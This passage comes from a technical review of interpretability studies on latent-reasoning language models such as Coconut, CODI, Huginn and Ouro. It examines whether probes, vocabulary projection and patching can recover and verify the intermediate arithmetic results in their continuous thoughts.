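The gap between right and wrong answers partly comes from how the search begins. When the model is right, the correct answer is always on the list at the answer position. When it is wrong, the correct answer is on that list only 46.5% to 56.0% of the time across models, and otherwise the search stops immediately. Of the wrong answers that pass this first check, somewhere between 43% and 77% contain a complete correct solution. That range overlaps with the 65% to 71% for correct answers in three of the four models. The correct intermediate results may therefore be nearly as common in some of the wrong answers as in the right ones, and the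 mistake may come at the end.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also examined correct answers for which the search had failed. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The reference solution first adds 36 + 40 = 76, then adds Rani's 46. The model's thoughts show 36, 46 and 40 but not 76, so it may have added all three at once. The alternative solutions in the dataset keep the original number of steps, so none includes this shorter solution. In another problem, the reference solution writes 30% as 30/100, while the thoughts show only 30. In a third, the intermediate result 21 is missing, although 210 and 2100 appear.

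They conclude that their rates are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. The search does miss solutions for these reasons, but it also accepts some that the model didn't follow, as in Bailey's problem, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the reported one.

### Proposing a solution without a reference

The first algorithm requires already knowing a solution, while the second requires only the question, the model's answer and the ability to rerun the model.

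It assumes that the highest-ranked whole number at a thought is the result of a calculation, then tries to produce that number from two or three operands using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The operands can be numbers in the question, the top numbers of earlier thoughts, or any of the top numbers at one nearby earlier position. That position is one thought back for Coconut and two back for CODI, which tends to show results at every second thought.

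Finding a formula that fits is often weak evidence on its own. Ten possible operands give 720 ordered triples, and combining these with 16 pairs of operations gives 11,520 three-number expressions. Many have the same value, but together they still produce a large share of small whole numbers. The evidence has to come from the next stage, where the algorithm changes one number in the question, runs the model again, and checks whether the top number at the same thought changes to the value the formula predicts. The algorithm makes three attempts per formula.

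Finally, the algorithm assembles the solution. It starts with the earliest step that produces the model's answer, then recursively adds the steps that produced each step's operands. The solution counts as verified only if every step passes.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe illustrate this with CODI on Llama. In their example, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has won 5 fewer, and together they have 10 times fewer than the number of medals given out. Asked how many were given out, the model correctly answers 390. The top number decoded from the third thought is 17, which fits two formulas, 5 + 22 − 10 and 22 − 5. The table lists the result of each formula after a change to the question, alongside the number then decoded from the thought.

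| Change to the question | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | 22 − 5 predicts | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The wrong formula passes one of its three attempts, because both formulas' results rise by one when the 22 does. The right formula passes all three of its attempts, in the first, second and last rows. The third row also supports it, since the number stays the same when the 10 changes. The algorithm doesn't require this, because it changes only the numbers that a formula contains and never checks that the others make no difference.

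The remaining steps are 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth thought and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer. The first passes all three times, and the second passes twice. The whole solution therefore counts as verified if each step must pass once or twice, but not if each must pass three times.

### How often the check succeeds

For the GPT-2 Coconut model, the algorithm finds and verifies a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step needs one pass out of three. The rate falls to 84% when each step needs two passes and to 67% when it needs all three.

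The 93% is the least informative of these figures because the algorithm keeps trying formulas until one passes. Suppose a wrong formula has a one-in-ten chance of predicting the decoded number after each change. It would succeed at least once in three attempts 27% of the time, and at least one of five such formulas would do so 79% of the time. If a formula had to succeed in all three attempts, the 79% would drop to 0.5%.

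The strict version has the opposite weakness. It rejects a good formula if the model makes a mistake on any of the altered questions or solves one of them by a different route. A three-step solution needs nine successful predictions in a row. If these were independent, an overall rate of 67% would mean that each prediction succeeds about 96% of the time. The overall rate is hard to explain by chance, and it's the best evidence so far that the numbers in this model's thoughts are the results of particular calculations on the numbers in the question.

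These rates cover only 460 of the 1,319 test problems. Every number in the question and the reference solution had to be a single token, because vocabulary projection can't show longer ones. The numbers also had to be different, so that the algorithm could identify which one to change. The problem that Hao and colleagues decoded, 3 × 3 × 60 = 540, wouldn't qualify because it contains two 3s. Selecting suitable problems therefore used the reference solutions, although the algorithm itself doesn't need them. Each step must also depend, directly or through earlier steps, on at least one number in the question. A puzzle whose intermediate results are only "true" or "false" wouldn't work, because too many steps would have the same result.

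Verified solutions are found much less often for wrong answers than for correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points for the GPT-2 Coconut model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong and is then more likely to miscalculate. Its mistakes may instead be inconsistent. The check only requires a formula that predicts what the thoughts show, so a model that always added where it should subtract would pass. But if a model has no settled method for a problem, it may do something different each time a number changes, and then no formula will predict its thoughts. In either case, a missing solution could serve as a warning that an answer is unreliable, though an imperfect one, since under the strict rule a third of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers also lack a verified solution.

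### A verified solution may not be the one the model used

The check changes the question and observes the thought. It shows that the number in the thought depends on the numbers in the question as the formula predicts, rather than matching by chance. It doesn't show whether the answer depends on the thought. A model could have 17 and 39 in its thoughts but compute 390 from the question without using them. If 22 became 23, the thoughts and the answer would both change correctly, and every step would pass. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to keep the question fixed and change the thought, as activation patching does.

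Ali's problem suggests that this is a real concern. In the assembled solution, the model finds 17 at the third thought and uses it to get 39 at the fifth. But 39 is already the top number in the second thought, before 17 has appeared. The algorithm ignores this earlier 39 because no combination of 22, 5 and 10 gives it. The earlier 39 is not a coincidence, since the second thought shows 41 when 22 is changed to 23 and 37 when it is changed to 21, and these are the correct new totals.

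In the version where Izzy has 6 fewer medals, the third thought correctly shows 16, so the total should be 22 + 16 = 38. But the second and fifth thoughts both show 40, and the model answers 400. The fifth thought would have shown 38 if it had added 22 to the 16, so it looks more as if the model had settled on a total by the second thought and kept it, including the mistake. This is a single example, and the second thought could contain a 16 that vocabulary projection doesn't reveal. But here a solution can pass most of its checks and still give the wrong account of how the model reached its total.

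Dilgren and Wiegreffe think the models most likely compress the expected solutions and still use them. The removal tests partly support this, because they showed that most of these models depend on something in their thoughts that is specific to each problem. But those tests replaced whole vectors, so they can't show that the decoded numbers are what the models depend on.

### What changes with the larger model

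CODI's rate of verified solutions changes by at most 8 points between GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, while Coconut's falls by up to 49. CODI with Llama spreads its probability over thousands of words, but the intermediate result still tends to be the highest-ranked number, which is all the algorithm needs.

Either model size or training could explain why the larger Llama model is harder to read than the GPT-2 model. The GPT-2 Coconut model replaced each written step with two thoughts and trained for 50 epochs, while the Llama version replaced each step with one thought and trained for 10. With one thought per step, there is no spare position to show the operands before the result. Training a Llama model with two thoughts per step would show whether model size or the training schedule is responsible.

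The Llama version also depended less on its thoughts in the removal tests. It may do less of its reasoning in them, which would explain why less of that reasoning shows up there.

Aswal and colleagues measured how often a decoded thought contains an intermediate result from the reference solution, and their own Coconut model scored higher with Llama (72.5%) than with GPT-2 (45.4%). But the Llama model's thoughts hardly change from one step to the next, and their decoded words tend to repeat the same numbers. Repeating the right numbers at every thought would score well on this measure, and also in the backward search, where each number only has to appear somewhere early enough. It would score badly in the second algorithm, which takes one number from each thought and would keep getting the same one. This could explain why Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Llama Coconut model does about as well as CODI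 in the backward search but much worse in the second algorithm, although the two groups trained separate models.

### Readable because of the written solutions?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their results may be an artefact of training on written solutions. Both methods train the model to write equations, so its hidden states could continue to encode the next number in the solution even where nothing requires it.

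Aswal and colleagues' controls let us test this idea. The researchers decoded thoughts in the same way from models without Coconut's feedback. One of these models had learned only to write solutions before they forced it to run with thoughts. The table gives the percentage of thoughts that showed an intermediate result, averaged over all positions, and each model's accuracy on arithmetic.

| Training | GPT-2, result shown | GPT-2, accuracy | Llama, result shown | Llama, accuracy |
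|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 0.4 | 1.4 | 30.7 | 7.7 |
| Written steps only | 28.2 | 41.9 | 27.4 | 53.3 |
| Coconut's stages with pause tokens | 62.1 | 26.4 | 58.2 | 26.8 |
| Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 42.1 | 30.8 | 9.0 | 51.7 |
| CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | 30.2 | 44.6 |

With GPT-2, learning to write solutions is enough to raise the rate from almost zero to 28.2%. This model also alternates between thoughts that show results and thoughts that mostly don't, a pattern earlier work had taken as a sign of how CODI reasons. The pause-token model has the highest rate, although its inputs at these positions are the same vectors for every problem. Readable intermediate results therefore don't require continuous thoughts.

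The averages make the pause-token model look better than it should, because Coconut and CODI show results at only some positions. CODI with GPT-2 reaches 70% to 75% at its best positions, while the pause-token model reaches 59% to 66% at every position. That difference is still small for a feature that was supposed to distinguish latent reasoning.

With Llama, a model with no training on the task shows an intermediate result in 30.7% of its thoughts, about the same as CODI. It gets only 7.7% of the answers right, so intermediate results in the thoughts aren't enough for high accuracy. The Coconut model with mixed stages, which sometimes practised other stages during training, shows a result in only 9.0% of its thoughts but has the highest accuracy of the Llama models that use thoughts or pause tokens. It still scores 49.4% with its thoughts removed, so most of its accuracy doesn't depend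 on them.

The check with altered questions was not repeated on any of these models, so the controls show whether the numbers appear but not whether they follow a formula. The pause-token model would be the natural one to test next. If its readings also changed as predicted, verified solutions would be no more specific to continuous thoughts than readable numbers are.

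## Probes and patching: where intermediate results are stored and whether they cause the answer

Vocabulary projection couldn't show whether CODI used the 17 and 39 in its thoughts to reach 390 on Ali's problem. Patching experiments on small CODI models show that, on problems with two or three steps, the answer depends on intermediate results stored in certain thoughts. On problems with more steps, most intermediate results can no longer be found. In models with billions of parameters, swapping thoughts between problems hardly changes the answers.

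### How probes and patches work

A linear probe learns its own directions instead of using those in the output matrix. To look for an intermediate result, an experimenter takes thoughts $h$ from many problems and trains a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ so that $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$ gives the correct value a high probability. The experimenter then tests the probe on new problems. Because $A$ is learned, the probe can find a number that the model stores in directions unrelated to any word, but the model may not use that number.

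Activation patching can restore an answer as well as change it. A clean run uses the original question, and a corrupted run uses the same question with one number changed, which usually changes the answer. The experimenter repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one hidden vector with its counterpart from the clean run. If the original answer returns, that vector carried enough information to undo the change. Otherwise, the vector may still carry the information, but copies of the corrupted value at other positions may outweigh it.

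A patched run is unnatural because the thought holds a different number from the one the question implies. Aswal and colleagues caution that interventions can push a model outside its normal states, and that several mechanisms may fit the same result.

### Two results in two thoughts

In December 2025, Cywiński and colleagues applied these tools to a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. They wrote 20 templates for three-step problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10 to make 1,000 questions. One question is the team problem from the tuned-lens experiments, whose steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

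Vocabulary projection showed the first intermediate result in the third thought and the second in the fifth, both with high probabilities even when the model answered incorrectly. The final answer didn't appear, presumably because the teacher's solutions leave out the last step. The 17 and 39 in Ali's problem appeared in the same two positions in a separately trained model.

In the first patching test, Cywiński and colleagues replaced one thought at a time with an average over other problems. When those problems had the same intermediate results, accuracy stayed the same whichever thought was replaced. When the intermediate results differed, accuracy fell noticeably only for the third and fifth thoughts. They count seven thoughts, including the vector at the opening marker, and replacing the last two with random vectors did not reduce accuracy. This fits their early-stopping results, in which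 accuracy peaked at five latent steps.

The test used only ten combinations of numbers, so problems with the same intermediate results would often have had the same starting numbers too. A thought that encoded the starting numbers 3 and 5 could have been mistaken for one that encoded the intermediate result 8.

The second test is better protected against this. Cywiński and colleagues replaced the fifth thought with the average vector for a different second result and checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, changing the 16 in the team problem to 20 should change the answer to 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer far more often than without a patch or with a random vector, but still not very often. One reason is that the question still had the same correct answer, and the model can partly work out both the intermediate results and the answer from the question alone.

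To see how much the thoughts could do without that help, they blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the hidden states over 50 versions of each template, which kept the problem's structure. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. Restoring the original thoughts raised it to about 20%, as did using thoughts averaged over other problems with the same intermediate results. Thoughts with different intermediate results did not improve accuracy. So the thoughts alone are sometimes enough, and their useful content seems to be mostly the intermediate results. Full recovery may be impossible for templates whose last step needs a number from the question. A problem like Walt's ends by subtracting from such a number, whereas the team problem's last step uses only 8 and 16.

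The same model could also answer directly or reason in words. These are its accuracies in percent, including on two more sets of arithmetic problems, MultiArith and SVAMP.

| Test | Direct | In thoughts | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 36.7 | 41.6 | 42.1 |
| MultiArith | 67.8 | 83.3 | 80.4 |
| SVAMP | 45.8 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

Continuous thoughts help most on MultiArith and not at all on CommonsenseQA. The gain on GSM8k is small, which makes sense if the model can often get an intermediate result from the question in a single pass.

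Cywiński and colleagues warn that more advanced latent reasoning models may be substantially harder to interpret. The model they studied learned to reason in vectors and in words at the same time, which may have kept its vectors close to language. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher that writes solutions, might develop representations that vocabulary projection can't decode. Their templates also fix the number of steps, so they knew in advance which two results to look for.

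### The last number takes another route

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used an artificial task in which every intermediate result is known and the steps have to follow one another. The input is a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and the results are

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

For the inputs 6, 9 and 7, $s_2$ is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which reduces to 5 modulo 50, and the answer $s_3$ is 5 × 7 + 1 = 36. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem. They trained a small three-layer transformer on such problems, using CODI's method with six continuous thoughts.

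The intermediate result $s_2$ was readable in every thought. Vocabulary projection gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the thought, and a linear probe gave it a probability close to 1. The last input, $x_3$, was not readable in any thought. A probe recovered it only at the answer marker, with a probability of about 0.85, and several attention heads there attend directly to $x_3$ in the question. The model therefore seems to store $s_2$ in its thoughts, retrieve $x_3$ separately, and combine the two just before it answers.

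Patching supports this. Changing the second number in the question from 9 to 8, for example, changes the answer to 44. With the second number corrupted, restoring the clean state at the opening marker after the second layer brought back the right answer every time. Restoring the first thought did so in about 80% of cases, and restoring the second did so in about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring the later thoughts never did. When the third number was corrupted instead, restoring a thought never brought back the right answer, but restoring the state at the answer marker after the second layer always did.

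A probe reads $s_2$ almost perfectly from the late thoughts, the fifth and sixth, but restoring either one by patching has no effect. These thoughts may hold copies of $s_2$ that the model doesn't use, or the corrupted value in the earlier thoughts may outweigh them.

In another experiment, Liang and Pan stopped the answer marker from attending to any thought or to the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Restoring access to just one of the first four thoughts recovered most of the lost accuracy, but restoring access to the opening marker did not, even though patching had worked best there. The simplest explanation is that the model computes $s_2$ at the opening marker and passes it through the thoughts to the answer marker.

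If so, the model finishes the first calculation before it feeds back its first thought, and does the last calculation after the final thought. On a two-hop problem, the thoughts would mainly carry a number. Three-hop problems are a better test of step-by-step reasoning because they have two intermediate results. Liang and Pan found both results in the thoughts, and again the last input went directly to the answer marker.

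CODI's training probably encourages this division of labour. Its loss compares the student with the teacher at the answer marker. At that point, the teacher has just written the last intermediate result and still has to combine it with the final input, so the student can match the teacher by having the same two numbers available.

### What disappears on longer chains

On chains of four or more hops, up to the longest tested at 31, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two. The final input still took its direct route. They describe this as partial reasoning with a late bottleneck.

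Their explanation is that the task discards information. Multiplying 3, 8, 13 or 18 by 10 and adding 1 gives 31 modulo 50, so after an input of 10 it no longer matters which of these the previous result was. In general, if the largest common factor of an input and 50 is $d$, then $d$ different previous results lead to the same next result. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor greater than 1 with 50, so this happens often.

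An early result stops affecting the answer once the product of the later inputs is a multiple of 50, which takes about ten random inputs on average. In a 31-hop problem, the model can therefore usually ignore the first twenty or so inputs without changing the answer. It still has to account for the last ten or so, but most of their intermediate results don't appear either. The model may compute them in a form that these tools can't read, or it may use an approximation that is often right.

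Prime moduli rule out this shortcut. Modulo 41, no input from 1 to 40 shares a factor with the modulus, so every step keeps all the earlier information. Liang and Pan found that accuracy dropped sharply for prime moduli and that even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. The model had largely failed to learn the task, so the unreadable result isn't evidence that it solved the problems another way.

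To check that the effect didn't depend on modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan replaced the multiplications with a fixed set of random functions on a finite set of states. When some functions merged states, only the last intermediate result in long chains was readable, as before. When all the functions kept states distinct, even that result was unreadable. Chain length alone therefore doesn't determine which results are readable. Liang and Pan conclude that this depends on the task's difficulty relative to the model and its training, and that merging makes a long task easier.

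Giving the model more thoughts, layers or heads didn't produce longer reasoning. On 31-hop problems, only the late results were found in models with anywhere from 1 to 20 thoughts, 2 to 7 layers and 2 to 8 heads. Removing the term that aligns student and teacher didn't change this, but removing both that term and the teacher's training on written solutions made the late results disappear. This is further evidence that thoughts are readable because the same weights learn to write the steps out.

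### Storing and computing in turn

Some of CODI's thoughts decode to results and others to punctuation. *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025), by Goyal, Peters and colleagues, proposes that they alternate because even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate with them. In Carmen's problem, one step might store the 10 and the 3, the next multiply them, and the one after that store the 30.

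Besides attention analysis and patching, Goyal and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that represent numbers. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden vector down into a small number of learned features. Interfering with the number features hurt performance most at the even steps. When they forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the odd steps. A model that spread storage and calculation evenly over its thoughts would show neither pattern.

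Cywiński and colleagues consider their results largely consistent with this, although the third and fifth thoughts held the results in their model. Different numbering may explain the mismatch. If step 0 is the opening marker, their third and fifth vectors belong to steps 2 and 4, where results also appeared most often in the tuned-lens readings in *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1*. If both groups number the steps the same way, however, they disagree about which thoughts store results, because replacing the even-numbered thoughts in Cywiński and colleagues' model with averages from other problems caused no loss.

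*Latent Reasoning Sprint 4*, another informal analysis, found that the hidden states of CODI's odd and even steps form separate groups along the two directions in which they vary most. The keys and values that later positions read through attention showed no such grouping. The difference between the steps' hidden states could have many causes besides storage and calculation.

The alternation is less informative about CODI because Aswal and colleagues found a similar one in Coconut, with a different strength and timing, and in the GPT-2 model trained only on written solutions. Coconut's alternation may come from its schedule of two thoughts per written step, but CODI and the GPT-2 model have no such schedule, so theirs needs another explanation. Aswal and colleagues didn't repeat the interventions on number features, so storage and calculation could still alternate in CODI in a way that they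 don't in the other models.

They also report that the match between the $t$-th thought and the $t$-th written step declines sharply along the chain, and take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. The decline is weak evidence against alternation, where every calculation takes two thoughts. The second result would then be stored in the third or fourth thought, so even a perfect alternating scratchpad would fail this test.

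### Influence and need come apart

Aswal and colleagues also patched thoughts in their GPT-2 models. They ran each model on a different question, replaced its thoughts with those from the original question, and measured how far its output returned to the original. On graph puzzles, restoring the thoughts had no effect in any model, which agrees with the removal tests. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together in Coconut and CODI recovered more of the original output than any other patch, while restoring single thoughts recovered little.

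The thoughts of Coconut with mixed training stages also strongly influenced its arithmetic answers, yet its accuracy rose from 30.8% to 39.1% when Aswal and colleagues removed them. Patching measures how much a thought affects the output, and that effect can be harmful.

Aswal and colleagues then looked for the directions within a thought to which the training loss is most sensitive. Removing these directions lowered arithmetic accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On graph puzzles, removal made no difference, but greatly amplifying the sensitive directions changed more of the Coconut model's answers than amplifying random ones. They conclude that thoughts can have a graded influence even where the model doesn't need them. However, the amplification went up to a factor of 100, so the result is better evidence of how thoughts could affect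 answers than of how they normally do.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut and CODI in larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the thoughts with the hidden states of a model that reasons in words, and report that the two have a similar geometry. They also trained a linear map from each thought to the hidden state at the end of the corresponding written step, which raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61.

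The baseline for that figure is a map that leaves the thought unchanged. A better baseline would always predict the average hidden state, since hidden states in language models tend to share a large common component. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the similarity is specific to a problem. The learned map is also very flexible. It has about 17 million parameters for a model with 4,096 dimensions, and the probing data came from only 1,000 problems.

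The interventions are more revealing. The table gives the share of answers that changed and the change in the log-probability of the target answer.

| Intervention | Answers changed (%) | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7 | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7 | −0.12 |
| Turn an early thought towards an answer | 21.5 | +0.85 |
| Move an early thought along the gradient | 24.1 | +1.02 |
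| Swap in another problem's thoughts | 2.5 | −0.05 |
| Swap in another problem's written chain | 95.0 | −4.51 |

Removing all the thoughts changed only about one answer in ten, and keeping the first one lowered that share by just two percentage points. This is weak evidence for Chang and colleagues' description of the early thoughts as causal hubs. Editing a single thought changed twice as many answers as removing all of them. But the gradient edit moves the thought in whatever direction makes the correct answer more likely, so it will raise that probability if the thought has any influence at all, whether or not the thought contained a reasoning step.

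They also claim that thoughts transfer a plan from one problem to another, because swapping thoughts moved the output towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written chains. If this figure counts how often that answer became more probable, chance alone would give about 50%. The swap changed only 2.5% of answers, so it is better evidence that these models make little use of the problem-specific information in their thoughts.

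Chang and colleagues turned their edits into methods for improving a model while it answers. With the model's weights fixed, they moved thoughts towards the states of written reasoning, towards a retrieved example or along a gradient. Every variant raised accuracy on every test, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Coconut with Qwen3-8B gained the most, rising from 50.4% to 52.2% on GSM8K. For that model, the validation accuracies listed for tuning the edits are identical to the reported test accuracies, so the settings may have been chosen on the test set. The gradient method, as defined, also needs the correct answer, which isn't available for a new question. The gains are consistent, but such edits could help for many reasons, so the gains don't establish what the thoughts encode.

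### Thoughts as a trajectory

Probes and patches treat thoughts mostly one position at a time. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, instead treated the six thoughts as points on a path. They ran GPT-2 versions of CODI and Coconut on all 8,792 GSM8K problems and measured how far each thought $z_t$ moved from the last and in which direction. One of their measures compares the lengths of consecutive moves:

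$$\lambda(t) = \log\frac{\|z_{t+1} - z_t\|}{\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|}.$$

In CODI, $\lambda$ is negative throughout, so the moves get shorter. In Coconut, $\lambda$ has a sharp positive peak at the third thought. Duraipandian and colleagues call CODI a stable attractor and Coconut an unstable, expanding system. They interpret the peak as a moment when Coconut explores several lines of reasoning.

The lengths of moves can't show how many candidates a thought holds. Coconut also makes an unusually short move from the second thought to the third, which Duraipandian and colleagues interpret as premature convergence. That length is the denominator of $\lambda(3)$, so the convergence and the exploration probably both reflect the same short move. $\lambda$ also doesn't measure instability in the usual sense, which is whether two paths that start close together drift apart. Duraipandian and colleagues acknowledge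 that $\lambda$ is only a surrogate and that linking it to reasoning would require causal tests.

In CODI, consecutive moves from one thought to the next mostly point in opposing directions, and a two-dimensional projection shows the thoughts in two dense groups. A model that switched between storing and computing, as the store-and-compute hypothesis proposes, would produce this pattern. But independent random vectors would also give a negative cosine between consecutive moves, about −0.5, because each thought is the end of one move and the start of the next. Only cosines clearly closer to −1 would suggest a regular back-and-forth.

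Aswal and colleagues tested whether a thought can be predicted from the ones before it. On graph puzzles, copying the previous thought gave the best prediction for both Coconut and CODI. On arithmetic, copying failed, and a small trained network gave the best prediction. So the thoughts change from step to step on arithmetic, where removing them lowers accuracy, and stay almost the same on graph puzzles, where removing them makes no difference.

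## Models that were never taught to replace written steps

Coconut and CODI learn their thoughts from written solutions, so the readable numbers in those thoughts may be left over from that training. Looped language models offer a comparison. They also compute in vectors before writing a word, but they learn to do so in pretraining, by running the same layers repeatedly. Researchers have found little sign of intermediate results in Huginn-3.5B, a much-studied looped model, but have found some in Ouro, another looped model.

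### A state that changes in place

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, which has only eight layers. The first two, the prelude $P$, turn the input tokens $x$ into vectors $e$. The next four, the recurrent block $R$, update a state $s$ that starts as random noise. The last two, the coda $C$, turn the final state into next-word probabilities $p$:

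$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

With $r = 16$ iterations, Huginn passes each token through 68 layers. In training, $r$ varied at random around an average of 32, and the loss depended only on the token predicted after the last iteration, with no term for intermediate steps. The training text still included many worked solutions, because it leaned heavily towards code and mathematics.

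A Coconut thought takes up its own position in the sequence, where later steps can attend to it. Huginn adds no positions, and each of its iterations replaces the state at every token of the question. Someone trying to read Huginn's reasoning might therefore find an intermediate result at any token of the question, and only during one iteration. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call Coconut and CODI width-based and looped models such as Huginn depth-based.

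### Single-digit arithmetic in Huginn

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Huginn on 2,000 questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and told it to reply with only the answer. Huginn got 19% of them right.

They read the state at the last token after every layer in each of the 16 iterations, using two methods. One projects the state directly onto the vocabulary, and the other, which they call the coda lens, runs it through the two coda layers first. The two methods often give different results for the same vector. The table describes the top five words for 100 questions.

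| Layer of the recurrent block | Plain projection | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Many numbers | Almost no numbers; words such as "answer" |
| 3 | Many numbers | Numbers mixed with words such as "Answer" |
| 4 | Almost no numbers; words such as "friendships" | Nearly all numbers |

Lu and colleagues suggest that layer 4 differs because its output has to serve both the next iteration and the coda. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) later found that each layer in Huginn's loop quickly settles on its own nearly constant output. This also helps explain the pattern, because the state cycles through four different vectors instead of converging on one. A readout that suits one layer may therefore fail on the next, no matter how long the loop runs.

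To look for reasoning steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 for 2 * 3 + 1. If the model worked step by step, the 6 should rise in the ranking of likely words before the 7. They tracked both digits with plain projection at layer 3 and the coda lens at layer 4, the readouts that worked best at those layers. Both digits rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the final result generally ranked higher than the intermediate one. Around the sixth iteration, the order reversed in most examples, and they don't explain why. They conclude that Huginn shows little evidence of a latent chain of thought, but that a subtler or more distributed one remains possible.

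The test is weaker than it looks, partly because of how Huginn was trained. The coda lens on layer 4 shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that iteration. Training stopped it at random iterations and always scored its prediction of the next word, which rewarded it for having the final answer ready early. So the 7 could rank above the 6 in this readout even if the model had computed the 6 as an intermediate step.

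The baseline is also too easy to beat. Lu and colleagues compared the two results with the word "the", and almost any digit should do better than that in an arithmetic question. Comparing the 6 with an unrelated digit, such as 4, would show whether it stands out. And they read only the last token, although Huginn could compute 2 * 3 at the token for the 3 and retrieve the result from there.

BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project, includes a few more examples. In one, Huginn added 732 and 359, and the top word for the third digit of the answer changed from 0 to 9 between iterations 22 and 23, giving 1091. The model revised its answer, but it could do that without computing a separate intermediate result.

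### A lens fitted to the loop

Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), loops its entire stack of layers. The version with 2.6 billion parameters runs its 48 layers four times. Unlike Huginn, Ouro is trained to predict the next word at the end of every loop.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, decoded both models with a readout that estimates how a state affects a later one. If $h_v$ is the state after layer $v$ and $h_t$ is a later target state, the lens uses

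$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right],$$

the average effect on $h_t$ of a small change in $h_v$, estimated from 1,000 text passages. Projecting $J_v h_v$ onto the vocabulary then shows which words the state is pushing the model towards. The tuned lens learns its correction by imitating the model's output, whereas this one comes from the model's own derivatives.

The lens showed only punctuation in Ouro's first three loops when its target was the last layer, but it showed meaningful words in the same states when its target was the end of each loop. For example, on the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", it showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop. In the second loop it showed "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, and "Italy" remained in the last two loops.

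On a longer version of the riddle, which asked about the currency before 2002, Wang and Reid counted how many layers and positions represented each word. In Ouro, the count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the loops, while the count for "euro", the tempting wrong answer, peaked in the second loop and then fell. Huginn had only five such places for all the words related to Italy, and it wrongly answered the euro. Part of Ouro's count for "Italy" may simply reflect its answer, "the Italian lira", since a state that leads to the word "Italian" would probably also make "Italy" more likely.

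Interventions give better evidence that Ouro uses such concepts. Wang and Reid took prompts whose answer depends on an unstated concept and replaced that concept's direction in the state with another concept's. Replacing it in the second, third and fourth loops made Ouro give the answer implied by the new concept in 38% of trials. Replacing it only in the second loop worked in 21%, because later loops partly restored the original concept from the prompt. The swap worked in 13% of trials in Huginn, but Huginn answers only 44% of these prompts correctly without the swap, so there was often no correct reasoning to redirect.

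Huginn does hold final answers. On "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the lens showed "Tokyo" by the third iteration and in every later part of the loop. But Huginn receives the vectors $e$ again at every iteration, and when Wang and Reid replaced them partway through with those of a different prompt, the old answer faded within about two iterations. The model answered the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when the switch came at iteration 12 of 16. Anything Huginn works out in its loop therefore seems to disappear unless the model keeps recomputing it, whereas a Coconut thought stays in the sequence until the model answers.

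### How many iterations a word needs

Most words may not need several steps of reasoning. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, recorded the most probable word after every iteration in eight looped models and noted when it stopped changing. In six of the models, including four versions of Ouro, 76% to 89% of the words in an answer were final after the first iteration. In Huginn, 33% were final after one iteration, and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations.

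Problem difficulty had almost no effect on how often the top word changed. Between the easiest and hardest levels of a set of competition maths problems, the average number of changes per word differed by less than 0.08. Huginn was a partial exception on plain arithmetic, where its top word changed 1.3 times on average with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers. These averages cover every word of an answer, including many that are easy to predict however hard the problem is. The few words that require a calculation could behave quite differently.

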